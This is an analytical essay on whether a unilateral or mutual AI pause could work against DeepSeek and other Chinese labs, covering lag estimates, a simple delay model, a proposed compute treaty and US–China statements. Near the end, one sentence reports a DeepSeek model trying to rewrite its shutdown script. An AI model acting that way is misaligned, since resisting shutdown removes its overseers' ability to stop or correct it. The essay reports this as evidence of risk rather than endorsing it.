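In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), machine-learning researcher and writer Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, the shortest recent estimate. Epoch AI put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier.

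At his investor meeting, Liang put the lag behind American labs at 12 months, then 12 to 18, then 6 to 12, and then, "simply put", two years. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports only the 12 to 18 months, which makes him sound surer than he was. He wanted to cut the lag to between three and six months.

These numbers differ partly because they describe different models. Raschka's three-month estimate is for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. An opponent of a pause can fairly use it, since it doesn't matter much which Chinese lab catches up, but it isn't evidence about DeepSeek. The dates also matter, because CAISI tested V4 Pro eight months before Raschka made his estimate, and a lag can change abruptly whenever either side releases a model.

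The tests also differ. Raschka used general benchmark scores, Epoch AI looked at one skill, and CAISI used its own selection of tests from several fields. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do better on well-known benchmarks than on other work, so some comparisons probably overstate how well the trailing lab's models perform.

DeepSeek's lag also depends on whether the frontier includes models that the public can't use. Raschka compared models that anyone can use. Liang said that DeepSeek was still well behind a larger American model that its developer had not made public. In April, Anthropic gave its strongest model, Mythos Preview, only to selected partners. A pause would freeze models like these along with the public ones, so the relevant lag is probably longer than three months.

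### What a one-year pause would buy

A simple calculation, with numbers meant as an illustration and not a forecast, shows how DeepSeek's lag and speed combine. Let *g* be DeepSeek's lag in months, *T* the length of a unilateral American pause, and *s* DeepSeek's speed during the pause as a share of its earlier speed. The calculation assumes that both sides advance at the same speed before the pause, so the lag stays constant until then.

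The follower reaches the frozen frontier after *g/s* months. If the pause ends before then, nobody has advanced the frontier, and the world has gained the full *T* months. If the pause lasts longer, the follower has moved the frontier forward by *sT − g*. Without the pause the frontier would have moved by *T*, so the delay is *g + (1 − s)T*. With a lag of six months and a pause of twelve, the results are:

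| Follower's speed (*s*) | Reaches the frozen frontier after | Frontier delayed by | American position at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 12 months | level |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months behind |
| 1.5 | 4 months | 0 months | 12 months behind |

A unilateral pause shrinks the American lead by *sT* in every case. It still gains time unless the follower speeds up enough, which in this example means to one and a half times its earlier speed.

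DeepSeek might slow down once it caught up, because it would no longer have better American models to learn from. Suppose it took six months to catch up at full speed and then moved at half speed. A year into the pause, it would be three months past the old frontier, and the pause would have delayed progress by nine months. This pattern seems to me to fit the evidence on distillation best, though nobody has measured how fast a Chinese lab moves with no one ahead of it.

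Anthropic says in a policy paper that America could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped chip smuggling, offshore computing and distillation. As a rough check, if the lag grew to that from six months over two years, Chinese labs would be moving at between a quarter and three quarters of the American pace. DeepSeek would probably move faster than that during a pause, because it could still use smuggled chips and offshore computing, and distill the American models already on sale.

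DeepSeek could also go much faster than it does now, though that seems less likely. Beijing might respond to a pause by pooling the country's chips, or Washington might relax export controls. DeepSeek might also get more help from AI in its research. Liang said the first purpose of its next model is to help build the one after it. But American labs would also have gained from AI's help if they had kept going, so this doesn't by itself make their pause pointless.

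DeepSeek's speed matters more the longer the pause lasts. If DeepSeek keeps its earlier speed, a five-year pause delays the frontier by six months, the same as a one-year pause, and leaves America four and a half years behind. At half that speed, the five-year pause delays the frontier by three years. If DeepSeek instead went 10 percent faster than before, the five-year pause wouldn't delay the frontier at all.

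If DeepSeek passed the American labs and published its model, American companies could download it and build on it, which would partly make up for losing the lead. They couldn't count on this, because a model more capable than all the others would be the most likely to fail the release test in DeepSeek's December policy. A mutual pause would avoid trading the lead for delay. If the follower also stops, *s* is zero, the delay equals the full length of the pause, and the American lead doesn't change.

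## Could China, and DeepSeek with it, join a pause?

The objection that nobody will stop DeepSeek works best against people who want only America to stop, but few people want that. PauseAI's *FAQ* says the activist group mainly wants an international pause, enforced by a treaty that China would also have to sign. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined supporter of a pause loses patience and says "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" to an opponent who keeps asking what happens when China continues training AI after America stops.

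Some advocates of a pause want the United States to start before China agrees to join. PauseAI (2024) urged individual countries, above all the United States, to pause right away, while admitting that no country would hold back for long if its competitors didn't. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, also wants America to go first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that America is serious, followed by hard bargaining over an international slowdown. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, and that America's lead is far too short for it to slow down that long alone. Under this plan, America would resume development if the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race,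 but as slowly as it could without losing.

So Lifland accepts the opponents' point about the lead, and sees a unilateral pause as a way to open negotiations. It might work as a signal, because stopping would cost American companies a great deal. It might also tempt Beijing to drag out the talks, since the American lead would shrink every month. The threat to resume should discourage that, but it is only credible while America still has a lead. With China about six months behind, the negotiators would have to work fast.

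### What a mutual pause would limit

One of the deals Lifland has in mind is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues don't think those two countries alone would be enough, because without global enforcement they expect the next closest country to catch up in a couple of years.

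The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of the arithmetic involved. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1, which the company gave away in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the treaty would ban a run of that size. People could keep using existing AI.

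To check compliance, governments would first have to find the chips, using sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, measurements of power use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s would need two to four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's reported stock, equal to about 20,000 H-series chips, could do it in about a day. So a small hidden cluster wouldn't matter much at first, but inspectors would have to know what every large one was doing. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips, because methods for checking a chip's use remotely are immature.

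The treaty would also ban research that advances general AI, which is its most unusual part, because better algorithms would weaken the limit on computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such improvements cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a company could train a model as good as R1 within the legal limit after about 15 months. One invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, is thought to have saved about two years' worth of computation. To enforce the ban, inspectors would interview researchers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

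Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, are less confident than Scher and colleagues that the treaty would work. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it isn't yet clear what is technically possible. The limits on large training runs look easier to enforce, because data centres are expensive, use a lot of power and depend on a few suppliers. The research ban looks much harder to enforce. If Liang is right that exploring continual learning takes very few chips, chip inspectors would miss the early work on the kind of advance the treaty most needs to stop. They would have a better chance of noticing when someone tried to scale it up.

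### Who decides in China

DeepSeek could keep Liang's promise to publish its models while taking part in a mutual pause, because a company can obey a limit on training and still give away everything it trains. His aim of building AGI does conflict with a pause, but the Chinese state can overrule him on that.

Beijing has intervened against bigger companies than DeepSeek. In November 2020 regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share listing two days before trading was due to start, and the next year they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. The state fund that invested in DeepSeek owns only about 0.25 percent of it, but Beijing doesn't need shares to stop a training run if it can regulate the company, its data centres and its supply of Chinese chips.

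The state also has some practice regulating AI. PauseAI says that China did not allow chatbots until September 2023. This is roughly right for chatbots offered to the public, which needed official approval. But the rules that took effect in August 2023 exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they give Beijing much more experience in deciding what companies may release than in limiting what they may train. Beijing would need new rules for a pause, though it could probably make them faster than Congress could.

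DeepSeek's safety record is a weaker reason for hope. Clark told a House committee in June 2025 that DeepSeek's models lacked American safeguards. In written answers to U.S. Congress (2025), he added that Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, had tested R1 for capabilities that bear on national security. But DeepSeek's December 2026 policy lets it withhold weights for safety reasons, which suggests that the company now takes such risks more seriously.

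However, the policy's test applies only to release. DeepSeek could train a model far beyond the frontier, decide not to publish it, and stay within its own rules. Withholding the weights would help against criminals who might download them, but it would do little if the model itself were dangerous, because DeepSeek would still be running it on its own machines. DeepSeek can also rewrite the policy, so a treaty would need outside inspectors in any case.

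### Amodei's terms and Beijing's answer

The most prominent American proposal to work with China falls short of a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he wrote that this pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. In his three-step plan, each company would admit evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Kornick (2026), in *Anthropic CEO likens AI fight with China to Cold War*, reports that Amodei suggested talks modelled on arms limitation.

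Amodei has since made two statements about a full pause that are hard to reconcile. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". On 6 December he wrote on social media that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally, but that if a truly global, verifiable pause included China, "then yes, we should do it". He thought the chances were "very low", especially of making it last, but said "we should try", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026).

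His first reason in November, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, would not count against a pause that China had joined. But he also mentioned AI's great benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, which count against a mutual pause as much as a unilateral one. So he seems to have given some ground that week, or at least to have clarified which pause he was rejecting. Anthropic had already set out similar conditions. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company as saying that several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and that each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

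Beijing reacted badly to the September essay. Amodei had asked for cooperation with China, but he had also warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world and asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to the Associated Press report *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

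Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, says the commerce ministry replied more harshly, calling the essay further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". But the Associated Press reports that the ministry was answering a different accusation, that Chinese companies were distilling American models, so Stan may have confused the two. Either way, Guo objected to the essay's tone and to the restrictions on China. He also said that all parties should work together on AI, and he didn't say that China would refuse a pause on equal terms.

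### Do chip controls get in the way?

Chinese critics noticed that Amodei was asking for two things that conflict. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator whom Stan cites, said that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised the same problem with the Associated Press: if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

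Even an agreement without new chip controls would freeze the American lead, and Beijing might suspect that this was its purpose. Washington, in turn, could argue that the same agreement favors China. Scher and colleagues list giving up the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their treaty, presumably because an advantage in chips is worth little if nobody may use them for large training runs.

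Amodei replies that without the controls, democracies couldn't risk slowing down. In his December post he called a full pause less realistic than a looser global slowdown. In that scenario, chip controls, action against distillation and better lab security would slow China enough for democracies to take more care. China would also slow itself somewhat, because the Communist Party would see AI as a political threat, as it once saw the country's technology companies. The two governments would negotiate limits on a few things, such as the worst military uses.

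This makes sense as a way to gain time without China's consent. It is less convincing as a route to a treaty, because Amodei wants to keep export controls in place even while the two countries coordinate, which offers China nothing on the issue it complains about most. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues is better on this point because it would aim export controls mainly at countries outside the treaty, so China would gain something by joining. Existing controls would then give negotiators something to trade, and they would also make inspection easier by leaving China with fewer chips. Smuggling makes inspection harder, since inspectors would have to look for chips that their owners have already tried to hide.

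### Signs that Beijing might agree

Some Chinese statements are more encouraging. PauseAI says that when the UN Security Council discussed AI safety, China was the only country to mention a possible pause. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that Yi Zeng, a prominent Chinese AI scientist, signed both the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments and a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Neither is strong evidence of what the government would sign in 2026, because a remark in a meeting doesn't commit it to anything and Zeng doesn't speak for the state.

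More recent official statements are mixed. Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for governing AI, and the head of the Ministry of State Security wants China to speed up work on its system for managing AI's security risks. But Xi also presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI. Beijing has an interest in Chinese models spreading abroad, and would probably object more to a treaty that restricted the release of weights than to one that limited only the largest training runs.

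The American and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. Before an AI dialogue planned for September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, advised against expecting a treaty but urged the two sides to share their worries about losing control of advanced models. Trump and Xi were due to meet on 24 September, ten days after Guo's remarks. Amodei's second essay credits the White House with steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline wouldn't limit training, but it is the kind of confidence-building and transparency measure that Scher and colleagues propose as the first stage in building up to their treaty.

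Singer thinks China's hostile answer probably reflected its rivalry with America rather than a permanent position, and that Beijing may change its mind as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Concordia AI's report of a DeepSeek model trying to rewrite its shutdown script is one mild sign. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and Trump's refusal in September 2026 suggests that Washington still wasn't. A mutual pause therefore looks unlikely soon. But the opponents' argument holds only if China would refuse whatever America offers, and no American government has yet offered a mutual pause.

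### Weights that are already public

A treaty could not recall R1, V4 or any other model that people have already downloaded. Governments could order websites to remove the files and forbid companies to sell access to the models, but copies would survive on private machines worldwide, even if DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all signed and complied.

Supporters of a pause can accept this, because they want to stop models that don't exist yet. PauseAI says it doesn't consider current AI an existential threat and that almost all of it would stay legal. If today's open models are tolerable, a pause doesn't need to recall them, as long as it begins before anyone publishes an intolerable one.

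Scher and colleagues insist on stopping before anyone trains a dangerous system, because otherwise governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which would be much more invasive. Once the weights of such a system were public, controlling its use would mean policing everyone with enough hardware to run it. If the current lag holds, Chinese companies might release the weights of models as good as today's best closed ones within a year. If those closed models are already too dangerous to release publicly, an agreement would have to hold Chinese labs below a level that American labs have already reached, which is harder to ask of Beijing than stopping together.

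Published weights would also weaken a pause after it began. Someone who downloads a model benefits from all the computation its developer has already put into it, and can sometimes make it much more capable with little extra computation. DeepSeek did this when it turned ordinary models into reasoning models. Scher and colleagues worry that future methods could get much more out of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or out of letting a model compute for longer when it answers. Either could make an old download more capable on hardware too small for inspectors to monitor. The better the open models are when a pause begins, the less anyone would have to improve them to make them dangerous, and the sooner the pause might fail.
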